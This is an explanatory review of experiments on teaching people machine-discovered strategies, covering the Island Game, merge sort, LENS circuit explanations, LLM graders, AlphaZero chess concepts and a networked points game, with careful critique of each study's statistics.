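
The researchers called this a world first for ultra-strong machine learning. The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is partly due to students taking the test a second time. Comparing the groups on their first attempts avoids that problem and still gives a gap of 2.57 marks, or 37 per cent of the scale. Including the excluded student raises the self-learners' average to 2.0 and narrows the gap to a third of the scale, which is still a very large effect.

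The conditions favoured the rules, though. Metagol's rules were written in Prolog, a programming language the students already knew. The self-learners had only a handful of examples and little chance to practise. In another experiment in the same paper, the rules reappeared on the screen with the questions. If that happened here too, the students didn't have to remember them. Grandparenthood is also unusually well suited to being taught by a stated rule. Finding the rule means spotting a two-step link among unfamiliar names, but anyone who has it can check a pair in moments. A game strategy may be easier to find or much harder to apply.

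### Three rules in the Island Game

In 2020, Ai and colleagues tested three rules of increasing difficulty in the Island Game, their disguised version of noughts and crosses. Their program, MIPlain, had learned what to do when a win is one, two or three of the player's own moves away. In the terms of the ordinary game, the rules are roughly these:

- With a win one move away, complete a line.
- With a win two moves away, make two pairs while the opponent has none.
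- With a win three moves away, make a pair that forces the opponent to block, and choose it so that you can make two pairs on your next turn.

To see the three-move rule on a board, suppose X holds the top left corner, O holds the top middle square and X is to move. X takes the centre, which makes a pair on the diagonal, and O has to block in the bottom right corner. X then takes the middle-left square, which makes one pair down the side and another across the middle, and O can block only one of them.

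Everyone in the experiment learned how the Island Game works, played a mock game against a computer that moved at random, and read what a pair was. The self-learning group therefore had the key concept and lacked only the rules for using it. Players first chose a move in 15 positions, five of each type. They then chose between two candidate moves in each of nine practice positions, and finished with the original 15 positions, rotated or flipped to look new. The explanation group saw text and pictures during practice, after choosing a move.

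The main comparison was between 29 online workers who had explanations and 29 who didn't, all with middling starting scores. The p-values below give the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if explanations had no effect. Researchers usually want a value under 0.05.

| Distance from a win | Result with explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | No better than the self-learning group |
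| Two moves | Better than the self-learning group (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Testing three types of position gave three chances of a fluke result. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.017. The fall on three-move wins is still significant at that threshold but the benefit on two-move wins isn't, so the evidence that explanations helped is weaker than the evidence for the fall.

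It is less certain how much harm the explanations did. Harm should mean scoring below the self-learning group, but Ai and colleagues report the value of 0.005 for a fall in the scores of the players who received explanations, after noting that the two groups started level. If the self-learners' scores also fell, perhaps because people were tired by the end of a session that could last an hour, the explanations did less damage than that value suggests.

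### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with the two conditions of the cognitive window, which are that a rule has to be small enough to learn and that using it has to save work.

The size condition predicts harm when a rule is too large for learners to find their way to it. It may seem odd that people who have an explanation still need to find anything. But the Island Game explanations described particular positions, so players still had to search for the general rule. Ai and colleagues put the largest search that a group can manage at:

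**B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ**

This is the earlier formula for the number of possible strategies, except that n is now the largest number of clauses (if-then statements) the group can take in. For university students, Ai and colleagues used four templates (m), two concepts (p, making a move and counting pairs), at most two conditions per clause (j) and four clauses (n):

**4⁴ × 2¹² = 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576**

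The students' limit was about a million candidate programs, and each extra clause multiplies the number of candidates by 32. MIPlain's three-move rule uses its two-move rule and has seven clauses when written out in full. That gives about 34 billion candidates, far over the limit. The online workers' limit was lower still, at two clauses or 1,024 candidates. Their limit is the one that matters for the main result, because it was their scores that fell.

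Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of a rule. In the position above, a player who has picked up only "make a pair" might take the bottom right corner instead of the centre. O then blocks in the centre, which gives O a pair with the top middle square, and X has to block that. From there the players can only keep blocking each other, and the game ends in a draw. A player with no rule might have looked further ahead and found the win.

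The effort condition predicts no benefit when using the rule takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem without it. To measure the work, Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. A board costs ten, one for its name and nine for its squares. Imagining a single move then goes like this:

- The question "which board can follow this one?" costs 12. The idea of a move is one symbol, the current board is ten and the unknown next board is one.
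- The answer costs 21, because the unknown has become a second full board.
- A mark to show that the step succeeded costs 1.

The total is 12 + 21 + 1 = 34.

When a win is one move away, MIPlain's rule amounts to imagining a move and checking whether it completes a line. People do that anyway, so the rule saves them no work, and explaining it had no detectable effect.

The rule is a shortcut for finding a win two moves away. By the same method of counting, it takes 13 symbols to state that X has two pairs on a certain board and another 13 to state that O has none. A player who doesn't think in pairs has to imagine O's replies instead. If four squares are empty, describing those four moves takes 136 symbols, at 34 each, before the player has considered how to answer any of them. The two-move rule is also the only one of the three short enough to fall inside the window for learning, and the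 only one that helped.

### How far to trust the window

A theory with two conditions can easily fit three results, because any failed explanation can be blamed on a rule that was too big or one that saved too little work. A successful prediction would make the window convincing, but Ai and colleagues didn't have one for the size condition. After the final test, they asked participants to describe in writing the strategy behind six of their own moves, and they estimated the limits of two and four clauses from those answers. The same study supplied both the limits and the fall in scores that the limits were supposed to explain. A better test would measure n in one group, calculate which rules are too large, and then teach those rules to another group.

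Written answers are also a doubtful measure of what someone can learn. People may leave out a clause because they forgot it, thought it was obvious or were tired of typing. But the students' descriptions did improve where the theory predicts they should. Nine of their 23 descriptions of two-move wins were of high quality with explanations, compared with one of nine without. The online workers wrote very few good descriptions in either group (two of 37 with explanations and one of 33 without), so the two-move rule may have raised their scores without most of them being able to state it.

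The choice of participants also limits the result. The main analysis left out the weakest players, who might have found the explanations most confusing, and the strongest, who might have been able to handle the three-move rule. The trials with ordinary noughts and crosses were inconclusive and the student sample was tiny, so neither can show how explanations affect these players.

A rule's size also appears to be a poor guide to its difficulty. In their other experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students Prolog definitions of four family relations, with seven questions on each. Students averaged about 6.2 out of seven on the long version of the great-grandparent definition, which has eight clauses, but only about 4.2 on the ancestor definition, which has four. Some students saw a shorter version of the great-grandparent definition, but the two versions differed only marginally in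 difficulty, and only under the hardest conditions. Lack of practice doesn't explain the lower ancestor scores, since that problem came last.

"Ancestor" is hard because its definition refers to itself. An ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor, so the rule has to be applied repeatedly until it reaches the right person. The effort condition can account for this because it counts the steps involved in using a rule. But it counts only 13 symbols for the fact that X has two pairs, and leaves out the work of looking along the board's eight lines to find them. That may be fair for an experienced player who sees pairs at a glance, but a beginner facing nine territories on three islands could find counting the pairs harder than anything else in the rule.

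The wording of a rule also matters. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught 99 people to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with explanations generated from logical rules, then judged six new cases alone. One group's explanations included every detail. A second group's explanations combined details that led to the same conclusion, such as "water or mud" for a plant that needs water. A third group's explanations left out details that didn't affect the answer, and a fourth group's did both.

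Grouping details made people more accurate than the full explanation did (p = 0.009). Removing details alone didn't make them significantly more accurate, although people whose explanations had details both grouped and removed answered faster than those who had the full version. Organising an explanation may therefore help learning more than shortening it. The comparison is uneven, because only 15 people had the version with details removed, while 44 had the version with both changes. Saribatur and colleagues also suggest that the full explanations may already have been simple enough, so shortening them could have had little effect. The experiment had no self-learning group, so it doesn't show whether any of the explanations beat practice.

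Participants' confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong, so they had some sense of when they might be mistaken. But those with better explanations were more accurate without being significantly more confident, so asking learners how sure they felt would not have revealed the improvement.

The general idea that a rule should be learnable and worth learning is still useful advice for anyone designing a tutor. Ai and colleagues used it again in 2025 to interpret a circuit-fault trial in which short explanations by experts helped only learners who had started well. The formulas are much less certain, and a designer who used them to decide which rules to explain would be relying heavily on data from one group of 58 people.

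### Teaching in ordered steps

If a rule is too large to learn at once, the obvious remedy is to teach it in parts. Ai and colleagues had suggested smaller chunks after the Island Game, and in 2022 Ai and colleagues reported an experiment on the order of teaching. It used merge sort, a standard way for a computer to put a list in order. Merging means combining two lists that are already in order into one. The program starts by treating each item as a list of its own, then merges lists until only one remains. For 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, the stages are:

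1. 4 6 | 2 5 | 1 3
2. 2 4 5 6 | 1 3
3. 1 2 3 4 5 6

A version of Metagol learned rules for merging and sorting. To stop people from relying on what they knew about numbers, the researchers replaced the numbers with fruits whose weights were hidden. Participants could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. In the merging lessons, they chose between two possible results and then saw the right answer. Half the participants also saw text and pictures showing which fruits to compare and which to place next. The sorting lessons never explained the rule. They only showed how many comparisons the program had needed and encouraged people to use fewer.

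The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on an abstract reasoning test were close to average. They divided them into four groups of 19 or 20, which learned merging first or sorting first, with or without explanations of merging. Everyone took the sorting test last. The score measured how closely a person's order matched the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. The paper's figures for individual sorting methods imply roughly these averages:

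| | Merging explained | Merging not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Sorting first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). Explanations made no significant difference to merging or sorting, and they didn't increase the benefit of learning merging first. The group that learned merging first did worse with explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

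Ai and colleagues explain the benefit of order with another piece of counting. Suppose that a person who knows how to merge needs u clauses to describe sorting, drawn from p concepts. Someone who can't merge needs k more clauses, drawn from p + c concepts. Learning to merge first should help when:

**u ln p < (u + k) ln(p + c)**

In Metagol's programs, sorting takes three clauses from eight concepts if merging is available and five clauses from six concepts if it isn't, so c is −2 here. The left side is 3 ln 8, or about 6.2, and the right side is 5 ln 6, or about 9.0. Without the logarithms, that is 512 possibilities against 7,776. The extra concepts enlarge the search a little, but needing fewer clauses shrinks it much more.

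The result fits this account, but it could also be a memory effect. People who learned merging first took the sorting test right after practising sorting, while the others did the merging lesson in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a lesson's position in the sequence could affect how well people remember it, but they think this can't fully explain the result, because people also changed how they sorted. Giving everyone an unrelated task before the final test would have made it easier to separate the two explanations.

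To see how people sorted, the researchers matched each person's comparisons with those of 24 sorting programs. Of the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, two used something like merge sort at least once in practice, and nine did in the test. This is striking because none of them had a background in programming and they had so little help.

Among people who learned merging first with explanations, the number using something like quick sort rose from 7 to 13. Quick sort is another efficient method, which involves picking one item and dividing the rest into lighter and heavier groups. This group's quick-sort answers averaged 0.83, compared with 0.73 for its other answers. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations helped people adopt a better strategy, but the group without explanations averaged 0.83 across all methods. After seeing the results, the researchers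 also chose to highlight the method that had grown most in each group, which makes it easier to find an impressive change by chance.

The study did include one advance prediction about explanations. Metagol's merging rule saves no effort compared with the simplest way of merging, so by the effort condition, explaining it shouldn't help, and the study found no benefit. This slightly supports the window, but the evidence would be stronger from a larger study. With about 40 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting only a fairly big benefit, of around 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller one that contradicted the prediction.

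We don't yet know whether smaller steps remove the harm, because explanations of merging weren't harmful to begin with and nobody received an explanation of sorting, the more complicated task. A direct test would return to the Island Game and give one group the whole three-move explanation at once. Another group would practise making two pairs until they could do it reliably, and only then learn how to force the opponent's reply. If the window account is right, the second group would have less left to learn at that point, and their scores shouldn't fall.

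### Support for each view

Learners who had the rule did better than learners who had only examples on the chemistry problem and, more tentatively, on the two-move wins. But a correct and readable rule isn't enough. All three of MIPlain's rules were correct, and players saw them in the same mixture of text and pictures, yet only one raised scores. The case for explanations therefore depends on identifying which rules are worth explaining. The cognitive window is a promising attempt to do this, but it has barely been tested.

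The merge sort study fits the view that people learn from examples and practice rather than explanations, because changing the order of the lessons improved sorting and adding reasons didn't. The chemistry result doesn't refute this view, because the self-learners had so few examples. With fifty examples and feedback on each, many more students might have found the rule. None of these experiments gave the self-learners extra problems while others read explanations, so they can't show that an explanation is a better use of a learner's time than more practice.

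The objection to ready help remains mostly untested, since nobody could call up an explanation in the middle of a problem. Still, making learners try first does not solve everything. In the Island Game, players had to commit to a move before they saw the reasons, as critics of ready help would want, but their scores on three-move wins fell anyway.

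## Explanations written by language models

In most of the experiments so far, learners read either a program's code or sentences generated from hand-written templates. In 2025, Ai and colleagues instead had language models write explanations of a strategy for finding a broken gate in an electrical circuit. Other language models rated these explanations highly, but people who read them did no better than people who had only practised.

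### Halving the suspects

The circuits carry power from batteries to a lightbulb through a network of gates. A gate passes power on only if all its incoming cables have power. One gate is broken, so the bulb is off. The learner tests the circuit by connecting an extra power supply to one cable. If the bulb comes on, the broken gate lies before that cable; otherwise, it is somewhere else.

Suppose eight gates stand in a line and each is equally likely to be the broken one. A test after gate 1 will probably leave seven suspects, while a test after gate 4 always leaves four. Ai and colleagues measure the value of a test in bits, where p is the smaller group's share of the suspects:

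**information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

| Test after | Suspects before and after the test point | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits |
| Gate 2 | 2 and 6 | 0.81 bits |
| Gate 3 | 3 and 5 | 0.95 bits |
| Gate 4 | 4 and 4 | 1 bit |

Halving the number of gates that could be faulty with each test finds the fault in three tests. Testing after each gate in order takes 4.4 tests on average, and sometimes seven.

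Branches make the groups harder to work out. In a five-gate circuit that Ai and colleagues give as sample input for their program, gates 1 and 2 feed gate 3, gate 3 feeds gates 4 and 5, and those two feed the bulb. Power connected just after gate 3 lights the bulb if gate 1, 2 or 3 is broken, so the test splits the suspects three to two and is worth 0.97 bits. Power connected just after gate 4 lights the bulb only if gate 4 itself is broken, so that test splits them one to four and is worth 0.72 bits. It doesn't cover gate 3, because if gate 3 is broken, gate 5 still gets no power and the bulb stays off. A gate therefore counts as "before" a test point only if every route from it to the bulb goes through that point.

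### From rules to sentences

Ai and colleagues call their system LENS. Its first part, Hopper, is an inductive logic programming system. Hopper learned the strategy in five steps, using one circuit for each step and building on the rules it already had. It first learned a rule for when all of one gate's power passes through another. It then learned rules for dividing the gates into two groups, counting each group, comparing the counts for different tests and choosing the most even split.

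Two fairly small language models specialised for code then described these rules in plain English. A larger model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation for someone with no technical background. The researchers instructed it to invent a name for each relevant part of the program and to avoid jargon and analogies.

Finally, three models graded every explanation from 1 to 10: DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet again, and o3-mini, which had written none of the text. The graders saw a reference answer by human experts, and their instructions mentioned depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy and helpfulness. For each of three lessons, the researchers read the top-scoring quarter of the explanations and picked one they considered technically correct. This check mattered because other highly rated explanations of how to divide the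 gates ignored the structure of the circuit.

### The trial

The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took unusually long. Of the remaining 144, 40 were in the self-learning group, 62 read model-written explanations and 42 read short expert-written ones. Everyone took the same lessons on circuits and got visual feedback on their answers. Both explanation groups also saw highlights in the feedback, so highlights can't account for any difference between the model and expert explanations.

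People then chose the best first test in 15 new problems, five each about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. Nobody received explanations for the pipes or lists, so those problems measured transfer.

The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Neither kind of explanation reliably improved scores on the task it described or helped people use the strategy on other tasks. However, with 40 self-learners and 62 readers of model text, the trial was likely to detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

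After these planned comparisons, the researchers split people by their score on the first problem into 56 high scorers and 88 low scorers. Among the high scorers, those who read expert text beat the self-learners on circuits by 1.08 standard deviations (p = 0.046) and those who read model text by 0.97 (p = 0.038). High scorers who read model text did about as well as the self-learners (p = 0.75).

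A difference of 1.08 standard deviations is very large, but it comes from few people. If the 56 high scorers were spread across the conditions in proportion, about 16 were self-learners and about 16 had expert text. With groups that small, the true difference could be from a third of a standard deviation to nearly two.

The way the study divided people into high and low scorers is a bigger weakness. It used their scores on the first problem, which appears to have come after the lessons, when the explanations could already have affected the answers. If the expert text confused some weaker learners, they would have done badly on that problem and landed in the low-scoring group, leaving an unusually able set of expert-text readers among the high scorers. The share of high scorers didn't differ significantly between the conditions, which makes a large distortion of this kind less likely, but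 a test before the lessons would have ruled it out.

The researchers also divided people by reading time. In the list task, expert text helped high scorers who had read slowly. In the pipe task, it seemed to help high scorers who had read quickly, but only on the harder problems, and the comparison with self-learners narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). It's hard to see why slow reading should help with one task and quick reading with the other. Because the researchers made so many comparisons, these results are best treated as ideas to test in another trial.

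### Length and content

Ai and colleagues suspect that the model-written text overwhelmed people, which would fit the cognitive window. In the lesson on choosing a test, the model's explanation is about 320 words and the experts' is 38. The experts essentially tell readers to compare the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The model's version first introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". It also describes the approach as similar to binary search, which is the right strategy for the ordered lists, but its readers did no better on those lists.

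The content may have been at fault too. The Circuit Divider is only a name to a learner who doesn't know how to divide a circuit, and the model's explanation of that, in the previous lesson, is confusing. It puts gates that get all their power from the test point, C, into one group and describes the other gates as possibly faulty "regardless of C's test outcome". In the line of eight gates with a test after gate 4, gates 1 to 4 get no power from the test point, so they belong to the second group. But if the bulb stays off, the test has ruled out faults in exactly those four gates. Ai and colleagues judged that this text described the learned strategy correctly, and someone who already understands the circuits could probably read it that way, but a beginner who took it literally would still suspect gates that the test had ruled out.

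The trial doesn't show which of these two accounts is right, because the model text was both longer and less clear than the expert text. The researchers could test this by comparing long and short versions from each source, after checking all of them for errors.

A similar system did help people in another experiment, which suggests that long text is not always a problem. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, had a program learn ten simple video games by playing them. Like LENS, the program stored what it learned as explicit rules, and a language model put those rules into words. Players saw only coloured squares and had to discover what each colour did. In one game, they read advice that green objects were deadly unless they had first collected white ones.

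The 40 people who received this advice learned faster than 40 who had only their own experience (p < 0.00001). They did at least as well as 40 others who received advice from human players. Among the human-written messages, longer ones helped more. The language model was Llama 3.1 70B, which is older than both models that wrote the explanations in the circuit trial, so the age of those models can't fully explain why that trial found no benefit.

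A player who reads that green is deadly in a game can avoid it without losing lives to find out, but someone who reads about even splits in a circuit still has to trace the cables and count the gates. The advice did not replace practice in games that depended on fast reactions. Players could also read the advice during play, so the experiment measured performance with help rather than comprehension.

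### What model graders reward

Ai and colleagues collected 3,024 grades for explanations of the circuit strategy alone. Explanations scored higher when the coding models had described the rules first, and when there were two coding models instead of one. The graders also preferred LENS's text to the hand-written templates from the earlier Island Game and merge sort experiments. They marked the templates down for lacking context and depth.

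One of those templates points out that a move gives the player two pairs and the opponent none. Players who read it did better on two-move wins in the Island Game, so the wording may have helped them. The graders still preferred text from a system that hasn't yet been shown to help anyone. However, they had only the words, without the pictures of the board that players had seen beside the template.

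The graders also missed errors. Without access to the learned rules, DeepSeek R1 proposed following the path from battery to bulb, counting the gates before and after each test point, and choosing the point that splits them most evenly. This works for gates in a line but not for circuits with branches. The explanation scored 8 out of 10 from DeepSeek R1, 6 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9 from o3-mini.

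Human graders might not have done much better. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with maths tutoring experience rated answers that a model had also rated. Their overall ratings put the answers in a similar order to the model's, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. *ExplainRoute* (2026) compared a model grader with three teaching assistants on replies to programming students. The model and the assistants agreed on the ranking, although they differed in how generously they scored. The study did not measure whether students learned.

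The weakness may therefore lie in rating explanations at all. A grader who knows the answer can unknowingly fill in a missing step that would leave a learner stuck. Rating them on depth and detail also favours long explanations. It would be better to test whether someone who doesn't know the strategy can solve a new problem after reading the explanation.

### Do stronger models teach better?

In a study by Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, 118 people each discussed with a language model strategies for solving a problem, then worked out the solution alone. People tended to get better results after talking to models that scored higher on standard tests, but the pattern was inconsistent, and some models were far from it. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a distinct ability, which developers would have to work on separately.

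This is a better test of understanding than joint performance because people no longer have the model when they start on the solution. But they had just discussed a strategy for that problem. Someone can remember a good plan and carry it out without being able to plan the next one, so a strong model could get better results by supplying better plans, even if it taught nothing more. Giving people a second problem of the same kind, with no discussion beforehand, would test whether they had learned to plan for themselves.

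Nobody appears to have repeated the circuit trial with the models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from ordinary maths. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 adults who couldn't write an equation for a fencing problem, and gave them three similar problems for practice. In one, 500 feet of fence surround a rectangular yard except for a 10-foot gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, people received one of four kinds of feedback:

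- the correct equation alone
- the equation with a diagram and an explanation that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written in advance
- the same material plus, after a mistake, two or three sentences from the model about that mistake
- a chat in which the model asked questions to guide them to the answer

Explanations did not reliably improve scores on harder versions of the practice problems (p = 0.094). That comparison counts the chat group among those who received explanations. Without the chat group, the published estimates imply that explanations raised scores by about 0.1 standard deviations and people's ratings of the feedback by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with the correct equation alone. Comments on a person's own mistake made no significant difference.

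The chat group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that only read explanations (p = 0.048). The chat group also spent 13 minutes on the practice session, while the other two spent about seven, so the extra time could explain some of its advantage.

Explanations didn't help, even when newer models wrote them, which counts against the view that they convey the strategy. But the correct answer to a fencing problem is unusually informative. Someone who wrote x + 2y = 500 can see from the right equation that they left out a side and a gate. The right test point in a circuit, or the right turn of a Rubik's Cube, reveals much less about why it is right. Explanations might therefore add more when a machine's strategy is hard to infer from its actions.

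Larger trials of AI tutors don't settle whether explanations help, because the tutors do many things besides explain. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that, among 7,200 students, results in supervised exams improved when instructors designed the AI tools. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of such research, concludes that the gains depend on how a tutor structures its help and how much students engage with it.

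### More explanation and more confidence

The maths learners rated explained feedback more highly without clearly learning more from it. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, found a similar split in 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot about political issues such as crime and air quality in the United States and India. People answered questions about the issue and rated their confidence before and after each conversation.

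When explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's text, people gained more confidence but not more knowledge. The overall association between explanation and knowledge gain was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Furniturewala and colleagues argue that explanations can support learning through "cognitive engagement", which they measured by counting words in people's messages that suggest reasoning, insight or uncertainty. But their estimate for the route from explanation through engagement to knowledge is negative and statistically significant. Taken at face value, this means more explanation went with less learning by that route.

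This doesn't show that explanation did harm, because the researchers didn't control how much the chatbot explained. People's own behaviour may have affected this. A person who types "ok" and "go on" leaves the chatbot little to do but explain more, and may also learn little. The topic also matters, because remembering facts about unemployment is different from applying a strategy.

### Reasons that are false but usable

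The explanations in LENS are much easier to check than a chatbot's account of its own reasoning. LENS uses language models to describe rules that another program learned, so anyone who can read those rules can check the description against them.

Researchers have to test indirectly whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. If the verdict did change, the edit counted as a faithful explanation. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, so bigger models may give learners more reliable accounts. However, a model can pass this test by predicting what would change its answer, without describing the steps that led to it.

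Other results are less encouraging. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a model's description of its working state changed when the situation was framed differently, even though the state itself stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit these explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and reasons when asked the same question twice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that different tests also rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results for the same model.

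How much a false explanation matters to a learner depends on what it gets wrong. It can misdescribe how the model works and still be right about the task, as when Claude says it adds by carrying the one. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes another non-classroom way of adding, in which language models use largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds and probably handle carrying by some other mechanism.

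An explanation that is wrong about the task is more dangerous, especially if it often works. DeepSeek R1's rule about counting gates along a path is an example. In the five-gate circuit, one path runs through gates 1, 3 and 4. The rule treats a test after gate 1 and a test after gate 3 as equally good, because each has one of the path's gates on one side and two on the other. But the test after gate 1 splits the five suspects one to four, while the test after gate 3 splits them more evenly, three to two.

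A learner who chose the worse test would still earn 74 per cent of the marks under the circuit trial's scoring. On ordered lists, which have no branches, the false rule would give the right answer every time. A learner could therefore score well on lists despite having learned the wrong strategy for circuits.

False advice can also keep people from discovering that it is false. In one of the video games that Colas and colleagues used, a player was mistakenly warned that green blocks were dangerous and never touched them in the first three attempts, while others touched them about five times on average and could see that nothing happened.

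## Learning a machine's strategy from examples and demonstrations

Some of the written explanations for the circuit strategy were confusing or wrong. Demonstrations avoid this problem by showing what the strategy does and leaving learners to work out why, though learners may fail to do so or settle on the wrong reason. Researchers have studied this kind of learning in chess, in a points game designed for the purpose, and in the records of professional Go. In all three, people learned at least part of a machine's strategy without having it explained in words.

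### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that became stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's neural network for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

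AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, which produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The researchers defined a concept as another list, v, that tells the preferred line from the inferior ones. At every step t, it has to satisfy:

**v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ**

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers for the positions at step t of AlphaZero's preferred line and of an inferior line. The dot means multiplying v and a position's numbers entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives the position a score. The score is at least as high along the preferred line as along the inferior one. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, the inequality is reversed. The method looks for a v with few non-zero entries, which keeps each concept simple.

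To find advanced concepts, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They discarded 97.6 per cent of the concepts at this step.

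To check whether a concept was new, the researchers tried to rebuild it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original ones. A concept could pass this test even if some players already knew it, because an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to use would barely appear in their games.

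The method produces numbers but no description, so Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through puzzles. Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the moves it predicted would follow. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

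| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players improved from 25 to 47 per cent correct. The paper reports a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15, but the gain is small either way.

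One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king. In the line AlphaZero expected, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because the pawn has moved. Someone who saw only the move to g5 would probably miss its purpose, but a grandmaster who follows the whole line can work it out.

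Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the link between the two examples may not be obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from zero to two correct answers out of four.

### What four grandmasters can establish

Elite players found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying a dozen or so solved examples, without being told the ideas behind them. This doesn't show that they learned the particular concepts. The solutions might only have taught them to distrust the natural move, which would help on almost any puzzle chosen because AlphaZero makes an unusual move in it. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think players who routinely look for surprising moves are less susceptible to it.

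The final puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers divided puzzles between the two tests at random, but each test had only four per concept, so one set could have been noticeably harder by chance.

A comparison group would have dealt with both problems. Schut and colleagues had already used the right kind with their machine students, training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less than the ones that studied a concept. Similarly, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. There aren't many world champions to recruit, but the researchers could try this with strong players below that level, perhaps with more teaching.

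The statistics are also less reliable than they look. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. But the usual formula would give a standard error of at least 0.3 for results this mixed. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

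Scoring only the final choice may hide some learning. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Schut and colleagues report that players sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. A player who does this has found the idea but doesn't yet trust it, and a stated reason might help them trust it. No grandmaster received a stated reason, so the study can't show what verbal explanations would have added.

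### A discovery passed from player to player

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler task, with 1,155 people and proper comparison groups. Players made ten moves through a network of 12 linked nodes. Each link was worth between −50 and 400 points, and players could see only the links leading out of their current node.

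The networks contained a trap. Links worth 200 points were easy to reach from the start, so a player who always took the biggest immediate reward could collect up to 2,000 points. The links worth 400 points were in a part of the network that players could reach only by taking at least three losses of 50. The highest possible score was therefore:

**(3 × −50) + (7 × 400) = 2,650**

Few people would find this strategy by trial and error. Someone who accepted one loss and then turned back would be worse off, and would reasonably conclude that accepting losses was a mistake. Nothing on the screen indicated what came after the third loss. The first 195 players had only six practice networks in which to find out, and none of them discovered the strategy. The machine could look no further ahead than they could, and it also settled on immediate rewards at first, but it could practise 20,000 times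 in about five minutes.

The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. For each of four networks, learners watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated the moves, tried the network alone and saw how their attempt compared. They then solved four new networks without help, and their solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation.

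In the human-only groups, one of 600 people found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups that began with machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. People in nine of these 15 groups kept the strategy through every generation, and the other six lost it.

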